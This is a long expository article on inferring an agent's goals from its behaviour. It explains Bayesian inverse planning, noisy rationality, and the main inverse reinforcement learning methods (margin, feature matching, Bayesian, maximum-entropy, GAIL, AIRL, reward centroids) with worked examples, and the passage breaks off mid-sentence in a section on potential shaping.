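# Inferring goals from behaviour when many goals are possible

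## What it means to infer a goal from behaviour

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to achieve from evidence, chiefly its behaviour. People do it constantly, for instance when they see a car slow down and guess that the driver is looking for a parking space. Psychologists study how people do this, economists estimate what consumers value from what they buy, and computer scientists build robots and software that learn tasks from demonstrations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the work in economics and computer science, shows that the two fields started separately and arrived at very similar mathematics.

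A record of an agent's habits can be enough to predict what it will do tomorrow in the same place, but knowing its goal is more useful once circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, so past sales give little idea of what Danes would buy under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe work in which economists estimated buyers' preferences from the market under the high tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. A machine that learns by watching does something similar, called transfer, when it uses a goal inferred in one environment to act in another.

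### Agents, environments and goals

A cook in a kitchen has every part the theory needs. The cook is the agent, and the kitchen is the environment in which the agent acts. A state is a complete description of the kitchen at one moment, including what is in the fridge, which burners are on, and how brown the onions are. The actions are the things the cook can do, such as fetching eggs or turning on a burner. The dynamics are the rule that determines which state follows from each state and action. They may involve chance, since a soufflé sometimes collapses whatever the cook does. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state ("when the butter foams, pour in the eggs"). A reward function assigns each combination of state and action a number that measures how much the agent wants it.

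A goal is what the agent is trying to bring about. One can write it as a set of end states (a finished frittata on a plate) or as a reward function, which can also express trade-offs (a good frittata, soon, with little washing-up). It is easy to turn a set of end states into a reward function. For example, *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) models agents in a maze that receive a small penalty for every move until they reach the goal and none afterwards, so an agent that minimises its total penalty takes the shortest route.

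A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone pursuing a goal. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) collected demonstrations in the video game Minecraft, recording the player's screen, key presses and mouse movements twenty times a second. Such a recording doesn't include the goal, so the observer has to infer it. Baker and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a line cook who goes to fetch two eggs. The cook may be helping to make a frittata or a soufflé, and the errand looks the same either way.

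### Bayes' rule for goals

The usual way to weigh one candidate goal against another is Bayes' rule, which Baker and colleagues write as

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to a goal before the agent acts. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would act as observed. Multiplying the two and dividing by the sum of these products over all candidate goals gives the posterior, the probability of the goal given the behaviour. The observer can repeat the calculation after each action, using each posterior as the next prior.

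This kind of goal inference is called inverse planning, because the observer works out how a planner with each candidate goal would act and compares the result with the observed behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is goal inference in which the observer infers a reward function that explains the demonstrations. The many algorithms in both families differ mostly in how they handle large environments and long lists of goals.

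Bayes' rule redistributes probability only among the goals the observer has considered, so a goal with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent does. However, according to *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024), the computation needed for exact inference grows in proportion to the number of possible goals, because the observer has to simulate a planner for each one.

### An agent that makes mistakes

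To compute the likelihood, the observer needs a model of how goals lead to actions. The simplest model is an agent that always takes the best action, but it breaks at the first slip: one false step has probability zero under the true goal, and the observer strikes that goal off for good. Most researchers therefore assume a noisily rational agent, which takes better actions more often but not always. If Q(s, a, g) is the total reward that an agent with goal g can expect when it takes action a in state s and acts sensibly afterwards, then

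P(a | s, g) = exp(β · Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b, g))

where the sum runs over every action b that the agent could take in that state. The number β sets how reliable the agent is. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows it comes closer and closer to always choosing the best action. Much of the literature calls this the Boltzmann or softmax model.

*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) explains why the formula uses an exponential, with an argument that goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Suppose that the odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their value, regardless of what other actions are available, and that the better action is always more probable. If action a is better than b by d, and b is better than c by e, then the odds of a over c must equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. The odds of a over c must also depend only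 on d + e, the difference in value between them. Only an exponential function turns a sum into a product in this way, so the formula follows when there are three or more actions.

The formula's weak point is its assumption about "whatever else is on offer", which fails when some options are near-copies of one another. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose a route across a grid with an obstacle in the middle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more good routes on the right, much like the one already there. The formula counts these as separate options and predicts that 23% will go left, but 41% did. An observer who trusts the formula would underestimate how likely a left turn is in this grid, and so would count it too heavily against any goal for which both sides are equally good. Only 37 people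 saw the extra routes, but the gap between prediction and result is large and in the direction that critics of the formula had predicted decades earlier.

The noise can be interpreted in two ways. Economists, as Rawat and Rust explain, assume that the agent always picks what is best for it, and that its choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything the agent sees. IRL researchers more often treat the randomness as part of the agent, as if it placed some value on varying its behaviour. Both interpretations lead to the same formula under standard assumptions, so an observer can use it without choosing between them.

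Choosing β is harder. Pitis points out that no set of axioms determines it. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice probability unchanged, so behaviour cannot determine the size of the rewards separately from the reliability of the agent. In a more serious version of this problem, an agent that pursues a reward function perfectly behaves exactly like one that wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that observation alone cannot reveal both how rational an agent is and what it prefers. The observer also needs normative assumptions, roughly a view of what counts as a mistake. Every result based on the noisily rational agent already includes such an assumption.

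### Evidence from the actor and evidence from the environment

An actor's behaviour and its environment both provide evidence about its goal. In a game, coins that raise the score, pits that kill the player and dead ends suggest what a player should be doing, even before anyone has played.

Hints of this kind belong in the prior in Bayes' rule, so Baker and colleagues make the prior depend on the environment. At the least, this prior excludes goals that nobody could achieve there, and it can also rank the rest. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) gives each goal a prior inversely proportional to the effort of reaching it, on the assumption that agents tend to pursue nearby goals. If there are two candidate goals, one two steps away and the other eight, the nearer one starts with a probability of 80%.

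Shah and colleagues observed that in many Atari games a player who fails to take the winning actions gets stuck or dies, so the game itself gives information about the behaviour its designers wanted. This information gets in the way of testing whether a machine can learn goals from people. They chose Minecraft, an open-world game, because it sets no single objective and allows many. A player may be looking for a cave or building a house, and nothing in the landscape makes either goal more likely.

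The two sources, behaviour and the environment, overlap when people have already changed the environment. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) starts from the fact that a robot usually arrives in a place that its owners have arranged to suit themselves. Knives on the top shelf of a kitchen are evidence about what the household wants, even though the robot has never seen anyone put them there. The environment is informative here because it is a trace of earlier behaviour. The pits in a video game, by contrast, would point towards the same goal even if no one had ever played.

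### The corridor and the crossroads

The environment also affects the likelihood, since it determines how much an action can reveal. Suppose four objects lie at the far end of a corridor, an actor wants one of them, and the observer gives each a prior of 25%. Stepping forward is the right move whichever object the actor wants, so a forward step has the same likelihood under all four goals. That likelihood cancels when the observer divides by the sum, so the posterior equals the prior, however many steps the actor takes along the corridor.

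Now suppose the actor stands in open ground, with one object far off to the north, south, east and west. At every step, it moves towards the object it wants with probability 0.7 and in each of the other directions with probability 0.1. (A noisily rational agent behaves like this when β times the advantage of the right step is about 1.95, because exp(1.95) is about 7, the ratio of 0.7 to 0.1.) The actor takes two steps north. The likelihood of these steps is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 if it wants the northern object and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if it wants any one of the other three. With equal priors, the posterior for the northern object is 0.49/0.52, or about 94%.

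Finally, suppose there are forty objects, ten in each direction. The same two steps give each of the ten northern objects a posterior of 0.49/5.2, about 9%. The observer is as sure as before that the actor wants something in the north, but cannot tell which of the ten objects it is.

| Setting | Before any step | After one step | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, four objects: each object | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
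| Crossroads, four objects: the northern one | 25% | 70% | 94% | 99% |
| Crossroads, forty objects: each of the ten in the north | 2.5% | 7% | 9.4% | 9.9% |

More steps north will never lift any of the ten above 10%. Only a place further on where their paths divide could do that.

These figures depend on how reliable the observer thinks the actor is. If the right step had probability 0.4 and each wrong one 0.2, two steps north would give the northern of the four objects only a 57% chance of being the goal. With the original numbers, a step north followed by a step east leaves the northern and eastern objects at 44% each. An observer who assumed a perfect actor could not infer any goal from those two steps, because no single goal allows both.

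*Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) describes an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, where a passenger on a shortest route can take four steps before having to turn towards one gate or the other. The paper defines the worst case distinctiveness of a layout as the greatest number of steps an agent can take along a best route while more than one goal remains possible. In the airport example, a single well-placed barrier reduces this number from four to zero without lengthening the shortest route to either gate. The definition assumes that agents never err, but *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) extends it to agents with known weaknesses by comparing the paths they would actually take.

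Keren and colleagues measure how long an agent's goal stays hidden in an environment. A related property, environment richness, is the number of goals an agent can pursue in an environment through visibly different behaviour. The corridor has a richness of one, however many objects lie at the end of it. The crossroads has a richness of four, even with forty objects, as long as the ten in each direction are reached by the same steps.

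How easily an observer can infer a goal from behaviour can vary between layouts of the same game. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a maze in which a mouse needs a key for every chest it opens, and compares the goal of collecting chests with a proxy goal that also rewards collecting keys. In many layouts the two goals produce similar behaviour, since a mouse that wants chests must fetch keys anyway. In others, a mouse that values keys makes long detours to pick up every key it can reach, so an observer can tell the goals apart.

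Shah and colleagues avoided simple games because the intended goal is too easy to learn there. This is puzzling because, by the corridor calculation, behaviour in a simple environment fits many goals equally well, and watching for longer does not help distinguish them. A learner in the corridor can make the right move every time without knowing the goal, either by assuming that the goal is any one of the four objects or by copying the forward step with no goal in mind.

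## How the main inference methods work

An actor walks down a hallway that forks left into a kitchen and right into a garden, with no way back from either. It turns left. Let x be the reward for each moment in the kitchen and y the reward for each moment in the garden, both between −1 and 1. If the actor chose well, the observer learns only that x is at least as large as y. The actor may love the kitchen, dislike the garden, or be indifferent and have turned left for no reason.

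The feasible reward set contains all the reward functions that fit the observed behaviour equally well. This set always has more than one member when all the behaviour comes from a single environment, so a method that returns one answer needs a rule for choosing it. Standard methods use different rules, so from the same left turn, one gives x = 1 and y = −1, and another gives x = 1/3 and y = −1/3.

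### Optimality constraints with a margin

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the first IRL algorithms in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). In the simplest version, the observer knows the dynamics of the environment and the actor's whole policy, and looks for one number per state, the reward for being there. An optimal actor never gains by deviating from its policy. This gives an inequality for every state s and every action a that the actor does not take there:

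expected value after the actor's own action in s ≥ expected value after a in s

Value here is the total discounted reward from following the actor's policy from then on. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is between 0 and 1. For a fixed policy, each value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the inequalities are linear in those rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear constraints, can therefore search all the reward functions that satisfy the inequalities.

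A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies every inequality, but it doesn't explain the actor's behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore choose the reward function that most clearly separates the actor's policy from the alternatives. For each state, they take the gap in value between the actor's action and the next best one, and they maximise the sum of these gaps. They cap the size of the rewards, because otherwise the sum could grow without limit. They also subtract from the sum a penalty proportional to the size of each reward.

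At the fork, with γ = 0.9, an endless stay in the kitchen is worth 0.9x + 0.81x + … = 9x, and an endless stay in the garden is worth 9y. The gap is 9(x − y), which is largest at x = 1 and y = −1. The reward for standing in the hallway doesn't affect the choice, so the penalty sets it to zero. Taken literally, the result means that the actor strongly dislikes the garden, but the only evidence is a single turn. Ng and Russell present the margin as a heuristic for avoiding empty answers, and the behaviour supports milder values equally well.

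They also give an algorithm for an observer who knows only recorded trajectories, not the full policy. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe it as an important first step but not very practical.

### Matching feature counts

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) addresses the easier problem of finding a policy that earns as much of the demonstrator's reward as the demonstrator does, even if the reward stays unknown.

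They describe each state by a list of features, such as whether a car is in the right lane or has just hit another car, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features with unknown weights w. The feature counts of a policy, μ, are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average. The value of a policy is then w · μ, the sum of each weight times its count. Two policies with the same feature counts earn the same reward whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's counts also matches the expert's performance. The algorithm works as follows:

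1. Average the feature counts over the demonstrations, and start with any policy.
2. Find the weights, with a fixed limit on their overall size, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is small enough.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training on a given reward) to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list, and go back to step 2.

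At the fork, the features are time in the kitchen and time in the garden, and the expert's counts are (9, 0). If the search starts with a policy that turns right, whose counts are (0, 9), the best separating weights are positive for the kitchen and equally negative for the garden. The best policy for these weights turns left, and the search ends. Suppose instead that waiting in the hallway were also possible and the search started with a policy that waits forever, with counts (0, 0). The weights would then be positive for the kitchen and zero for the garden. The learner turns left in both cases, but the garden's inferred weight depends on the arbitrary choice of starting policy. Abbeel and Ng state that their algorithm need not recover the true reward.

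Their theorem gives a very conservative estimate of how many demonstrations are enough. With 64 features and rewards of at most 1 in size, it guarantees with 95% confidence that about 100,000 demonstrations are enough for the learner's average reward per step to be within 0.1 of the expert's. In their simulations on a 128-by-128 grid with 64 regions, a few demonstrations brought the learner close to the expert, while methods that copied the expert's actions directly needed far more.

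The researchers also tested the algorithm in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five driving styles for two minutes each. When the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible, he or she was in a collision 11.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the learned policy, and the inferred weight on collisions was +0.234. When the demonstrator drove carefully and avoided every collision, the weight was −0.077 and the learned policy almost never crashed. Other behaviour matched less closely. In the reckless style, the demonstrator spent 47% of the time in the middle lane and the learned policy spent 32%. The researchers picked each final policy by inspection after 30 rounds of the algorithm, so the test shows that the algorithm produced a good imitation, but not that it could identify the best one by itself.

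### A probability for every reward function

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use Bayes' rule to assign a posterior probability to every reward function. The observer supplies the dynamics, a prior over reward functions and a set of observed state-action pairs. The likelihood comes from the noisily rational model, so the demonstrations can be incomplete and the actor can make mistakes.

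An actor's usual action in one state might lead back to that state with probability 0.4 and to each of two others with probability 0.3. The actor may be after any of the three, so a distribution over possible goals is needed. A uniform prior leaves all three open. If most states probably don't matter, a prior concentrated near zero is more suitable. If a few states are goals and the rest are worth little, the prior can favour values at the two ends of the range.

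To get a single answer, Ramachandran and Amir average the reward functions, weighted by posterior probability. At the fork, with a uniform prior and a very reliable actor, the posterior is spread evenly over the triangle of points where x is greater than y. The average is x = 1/3 and y = −1/3.

This average is also the right reward to act on. A fixed policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so its average value over the candidate reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. A policy that is best for the average reward is therefore best on average over the posterior. However, the average can be a misleading description of what the actor wants. If an actor wants one of ten objects and the observer can't tell which, the average gives all ten the same modest reward, although the actor cares about only one.

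Ramachandran and Amir also prove that when the actor's policy is optimal and completely known, Ng and Russell's margin method returns the most probable reward function under a prior that peaks sharply at zero. Choosing the widest margin therefore amounts to choosing a prior. Ramachandran and Amir prefer to average over the posterior rather than take its peak, because the posterior in IRL typically has several peaks.

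Computing the average exactly is impractical even in small environments, so their algorithm, PolicyWalk, draws samples. It starts from a random reward function and finds the best policy for it. It then proposes a slightly different reward function, updates the policy if a better one now exists, and moves to the proposal with a probability that depends on how the posterior probabilities of the two reward functions compare. After many repetitions, the reward functions it visits form a sample from the posterior.

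They compared the Bayesian method with Ng and Russell's in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states. One actor had not finished learning its task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. The Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards and led to better policies. The test favoured the Bayesian method because both actors made mistakes, which it allows for, while Ng and Russell's method assumes an optimal actor.

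PolicyWalk is slow because it may have to plan again for each new reward function it samples. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a method that samples the values of actions instead of reward functions and calculates the rewards from those values, which takes much less computation. The method scales better than PolicyWalk and can handle continuous spaces.

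### Maximum entropy

Many mixtures of behaviour can have the same feature counts. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose among them by entropy, a measure of how evenly a probability distribution is spread. Of all the distributions over paths that reproduce the expert's average feature counts, they take the one with the highest entropy. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the resulting reward as the most non-committal one consistent with the demonstrations. When actions have certain outcomes, the distribution is

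P(path) = exp(w · f(path)) / Z

where f(path) lists the total of each feature along the path, and Z is the sum of the exponentials over all paths. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path worth one unit more is about 2.7 times as likely.

The observer fits the weights by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step to make the demonstrations more probable. The gradient has a simple form:

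gradient = expert's average feature counts − feature counts expected under the current weights

If the expert drives on motorways more than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up. The fit is complete when the predicted counts match the expert's.

Suppose the observer sees the actor at the fork on several days, and it turns left three times out of four. Each visit to the kitchen or garden counts once, without discounting. With both weights at zero, the model gives a left turn a probability of 0.5, so the gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = +0.25 for the kitchen and −0.25 for the garden. After one step of size 1, that probability rises to 0.62. The weights settle at 0.55 and −0.55, where the odds of a left turn are three to one, as observed. If the actor had turned left every day, the gap between the weights would have kept growing, because no finite gap makes a left turn certain.

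The entropy rule determines which behaviour to expect, but different rewards can still predict that behaviour equally well. For example, adding 1 to both weights would leave the probabilities unchanged. The weights found are symmetric around zero only because the search started at zero.

When the environment includes chance events, the natural extension is to multiply each path's weight by the probability of those events, but this gives odd predictions about gambles. Suppose a lottery ticket wins with probability 1%, winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0 and not buying is worth 1. The path in which the actor buys and wins has weight 0.01 × exp(10), or about 220. Not buying has weight 2.7, so the model predicts that the actor buys a ticket 99% of the time, as if it could choose to win. Maximum causal entropy IRL avoids this by letting each choice depend only on what the actor knows when it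 acts. Buying is worth 0.1 on average, so the predicted chance of a purchase falls to 29%. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this method the most popular formulation of IRL.

Maximum-entropy methods have worked at a large scale on road routes. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008) learned route preferences from more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers, then predicted a driver's next turn, route and destination. Predicting the destination is goal inference in the everyday sense, and the learned preferences give the likelihood of the observed driving for each possible destination. Google Maps later fitted a model with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved route quality, by its own measure, by 16–24%. Rawat and Rust know of no larger published application of IRL.

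### Learning against a discriminator

Abbeel and Ng's step 2 can also serve as a test to tell the expert from imitators. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* describes the inferred reward as a classifier that separates the expert from every policy found so far. The learner must then find a policy that the classifier labels as the expert's.

Adversarial methods build on this idea with neural networks. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, introduced the best-known one, GAIL. GAIL needs expert demonstrations and an environment in which the learner can practise. A network called the discriminator learns to estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert rather than the learner. The learner gets a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert. Training alternates between the two until the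 discriminator can no longer tell the learner's pairs from the expert's.

Once the learner behaves exactly like the expert, the discriminator can do no better than output 1/2 for every pair that either of them produces, so it no longer supplies an informative reward. Because the method selects behaviour without determining the goal, a learner trained this way would turn left at the fork, but the finished discriminator would give it no reason to prefer kitchens to gardens.

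Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine changed the discriminator in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), so that a reward remains at the end. Their method, AIRL, uses

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s) + γ · h(s′) − h(s)

Here D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, π(a | s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. When the learner matches the expert, D is again 1/2, but this now requires exp(f) to equal π(a | s), so f still contains information about which actions are better. The term g is meant to capture the reward for each state. The terms with h can absorb bonuses for progress, such as a bonus for each step towards the kitchen. These bonuses help explain behaviour in one layout but may mislead in another.

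Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state, each action has a predictable outcome, and the environment meets a condition on how its states connect. When several rewards explain the behaviour equally well, AIRL therefore favours those that depend only on the state. If the kitchen and garden swapped sides, a learner using a correctly recovered g would turn right, while one that had copied the policy would still turn left.

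### Goal recognition by planning

Miquel Ramírez and Hector Geffner developed a method for an observer who has a short list of possible goals and may have seen only part of one journey. Each goal is a set of end states. The observer also needs a description of the available actions and their costs, which an ordinary planning program can use to find the lowest-cost way to reach any goal.

In their first version, from 2009, a goal stays on the list if some optimal plan for it includes the observed actions. In the probabilistic version of 2010, the planner solves two problems for each goal. It finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and the cheapest plan that doesn't. If Δ is the cost of the first minus the cost of the second, then

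P(observed actions | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ))

where β again measures how reliable the actor is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal.

Suppose an office worker walks past a noticeboard. The coffee machine is 6 steps away via the noticeboard and 8 by the best other route, so Δ = −2. The printer is 10 steps away via the noticeboard and 6 otherwise, so Δ = 4. With β = 1, the likelihoods are 0.88 and 0.018, and if both goals were equally probable at first, the coffee machine now has a probability of 98%. If a water cooler stands beside the coffee machine and takes just as many steps to reach, the two each have a probability of just under 50%.

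The method ranks goals tied in this way by the prior alone, as in the corridor, where every plan includes the observed steps and so every likelihood equals 1.

The method takes little computation because it solves only two planning problems per goal and needs no training on earlier demonstrations. Its main limitation is that it considers only a fixed list of goals. If the office worker is heading for the lift and the lift isn't on the list, the observer may still be 98% sure that the goal is coffee. Later methods add goals during inference, for instance with particle filters or suggestions from a language model.

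### Averaging over the feasible set

Much recent work starts from the feasible reward set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) explain in *Offline Inverse RL* that estimating the whole set postpones choosing a single reward. An observer who has to act in a new environment must make that choice, because rewards that explain the same behaviour in the old environment can lead to different policies in the new one.

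Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, classify existing methods by how they handle risk. Many algorithms pick any reward that fits the observed behaviour, without knowing whether it is the right one. A more cautious approach picks the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, but this can be too conservative and is hard to compute. Bayesian IRL averages over the possible rewards. Lazzati and Metelli prefer this approach but object to its usual uniform prior.

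Lazzati and Metelli object that a prior can be even over rewards but uneven over behaviour. For example, a fork might lead to a room with two chairs on the left and a room with one chair on the right, where only sitting in a chair brings any reward. If each chair's reward is drawn independently from the same range, the best chair is on the left two times in three, so the observer expects a left turn before seeing any behaviour. This assumption may be reasonable, since the left room has more chairs, but Lazzati and Metelli want a rule for observers who have no knowledge to support it. They construct priors that give equal weight to every policy of the relevant kind in the environment where the demonstrations took place.

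The average reward under such a prior, the reward centroid, turns out to have a very simple formula. For an optimal actor with one fixed action per state, it is, after rescaling:

- 1 for the action the actor took in a state it visited
- 0 for every other action in that state
- 1/A for every action in a state it never visited, where A is the number of actions

The centroid can be computed without sampling. For an actor that follows the maximum causal entropy model, it is the logarithm of the probability of each action. For the noisily rational actor of Bayesian IRL, it is the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the probability of the actor's most common action in the same state.

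Suppose the kitchen and garden in the original fork swap sides. Every state has two actions, and γ = 0.9. Turning left repeats the actor's old move and earns 1, then 4.5 in the unfamiliar garden, for a total of 5.5. Turning right earns nothing for the move itself, but 9 in the kitchen, where the learner can keep copying the actor. Under the centroid, the learner therefore goes to the kitchen. With γ = 0.5, the totals would be 1.5 for left and 1 for right, so the learner would go to the garden.

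In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli found the same tendency to replay actions. In one simulation, the expert moved right for a few steps and stopped, and the learner had to act in a second grid where the arrow actions worked in reverse. The centroid policy closely resembled a policy built to reproduce the expert's frequencies of states and actions. It mainly differed by giving all visited states equal importance, however often the expert visited them. An observer who treats all policies as equally likely beforehand thus comes close to imitating the expert. To infer a goal that goes beyond the demonstrated actions, the observer has to consider some goals more plausible than others.

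### Demonstrators who are never optimal

Most real demonstrators make mistakes, and different people make different ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives each demonstrator a limit ε on how far their performance may fall short of the best possible. A reward function stays in the feasible set only if every demonstrator's performance, measured by that function, is within their limit. Each new demonstrator therefore either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged.

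A constant reward passes every such test, because all behaviour scores equally under it. To choose among the rewards that pass, the method compares the demonstrators with a baseline that the observer believes is much worse, such as random behaviour. It picks the reward under which the demonstrators outperform this baseline by the most on average.

The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that carry a traveller to another cell. In one experiment, each demonstrator knew how to use just one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the inferred reward, so zero is a perfect score. The shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. For a maximum-entropy method, it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. At any given portal, nineteen of the twenty demonstrators behave as if it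 weren't there, so a method that fits the pooled behaviour learns from the majority.

When each demonstrator was instead more skilled than the last, with the twentieth knowing every portal, the shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002. The maximum-entropy method's shortfall also fell, from 0.594 to 0.330.

Kim and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on arithmetic tasks that required calls to five tools. Each of the five demonstrators could use only one tool correctly. They tested whether the trained model rated a perfect answer above one with at most one mistake. It did so 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method; chance would give 50%. The score rose from 64% with one demonstrator to 75% with five.

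The guarantees depend on the limits being right. If ε is too small for even one demonstrator, the set excludes the true reward. If it is too large, the demonstration rules out little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on held-out data, but they acknowledge that a more principled way of setting them is still missing.

### Many tasks at once

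Experience with other goals in the same environment also provides evidence. In *Basis for Intentions*, Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine (2022) first train an agent by reinforcement learning on many tasks. The agent learns a shared set of features that it can combine into the reward for each task, and it learns how its actions affect those features later on. When it watches a demonstrator pursue a new goal, it mainly has to learn how that goal weights the features. The method inferred rewards from fewer than 100 demonstrations, up to ten times more accurately than earlier methods pretrained on other IRL problems. The practice tasks act as a prior because they make goals built from familiar features easier to infer.

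Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do without practice tasks and pool demonstrations from many agents who want different things. Commuters, for example, differ in how much they care about speed, cost and crowding, but these same few concerns may explain most of their choices. The method assumes that each agent's policy, written as log-odds between actions, is a weighted sum of a small number of shared patterns. It works in three stages:

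1. Fit the shared patterns and each agent's weights to all the recorded choices together.
2. Convert each pattern into a reward pattern, which is the expensive step.
3. Combine the reward patterns with each agent's weights to get that agent's reward function.

Researchers can infer an agent's reward in a part of the environment it has never visited if the agents that did go there differ enough in their preferences to reveal the shared patterns.

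Pooling doesn't remove the basic ambiguity of rewards. Tran and colleagues resolve it by fixing the average reward over the actions in each state, weighted by a reference policy. If every agent's true reward satisfies this condition, only one reward function fits each agent's policy. Behaviour in the original environment can't show whether the condition holds.

They tested the method in three simulations with known rewards: navigation through four rooms, highway driving and a recommender system. With 500 decisions from each of 128 agents, they measured how closely the inferred rewards correlated with the true ones in states that the agent itself had not visited.

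| Simulation | Pooled method | Each agent separately |
|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Recommender system | 0.78 | 0.18 |

Going from 8 agents to 128 multiplied the pooled method's computing time by about 1.8, whereas the separate method's time grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In the recommender simulation, the researchers also made each user's favourite genre scarcer, which pushed users into less familiar states. The pooled method performed about equally well however much time users spent in those states. Two methods that treated users separately lost 17 to 18 percentage points of performance for every additional tenth of the time users spent there. The simulated users' preferences had only four dimensions, which suits a method that looks for a few shared patterns. Tran and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real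 behavioural data.

### Assumptions and tie-breaking rules compared

| Method | Goal space | Assumption about the actor | Tie-breaking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin method (Ng and Russell) | A reward for each state, or weights on features | Optimal | Widest margin over other actions, small rewards |
| Feature matching (Abbeel and Ng) | Weights on known features | Performs well under some weights | Any policy with matching counts; the reward can stay unknown |
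| Bayesian IRL (Ramachandran and Amir) | All reward functions the prior allows | Noisily rational | Prior, then the posterior average |
| Maximum-entropy IRL (Ziebart and colleagues) | Weights on known features | Better paths exponentially more likely | Most even distribution over paths |
| GAIL | None; it learns a policy | Worth copying | Match the expert's behaviour |
| AIRL | Neural-network reward | Follows the maximum causal entropy model | Reward depends only on the state |
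| Goal recognition by planning | Fixed list of end states | Prefers cheaper plans | Prior over the list |
| Reward centroid (Lazzati and Metelli) | Feasible reward set within set bounds | Optimal, maximum causal entropy or noisily rational | Average, with equal weight for every policy |
| Imperfect demonstrators (Kim and colleagues) | Rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's limit | Within a stated distance of optimal | Greatest lead over a poor baseline |
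| Multi-task IRL (Tran and colleagues) | One reward per agent, from shared patterns | Follows the maximum causal entropy model | Fixed average reward in each state |

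## Proofs about behaviour seen in a single environment

An observer could watch one actor in one environment forever and still need a tie-breaking rule to choose among the goals that fit its behaviour. Once the observer has learned how often the actor takes each action in each state, further watching adds nothing, because the observer can already predict everything the actor will do there. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked whether the behaviour of an optimal controller reveals the costs it minimises. In general it does not, and later proofs establish how much remains undetermined.

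### The feasible reward set

Suppose the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factor γ and the actor's complete policy π, and also knows that the actor is optimal. The feasible reward set is then

{ r : from every state, no policy earns a higher expected discounted total of r than π }

The all-zero reward always belongs to this set, because it makes every policy optimal. The opposite extreme, a reward of 1 for whatever the actor does and 0 for anything else, also belongs, because the actor then gets the maximum reward at every step. Explanations that people would find more natural, such as liking the kitchen or disliking the garden, lie between these two.

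The size of the set depends on the environment. In a corridor where the only possible action is a step forward, there is only one policy, so the set contains every reward function.

### Potential shaping

There is a recipe for turning one feasible reward function into infinitely many others. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, with zero for end states, and change the reward for a step from state s to state s′ to

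r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the added terms, each discounted by the time at which it arrives, are

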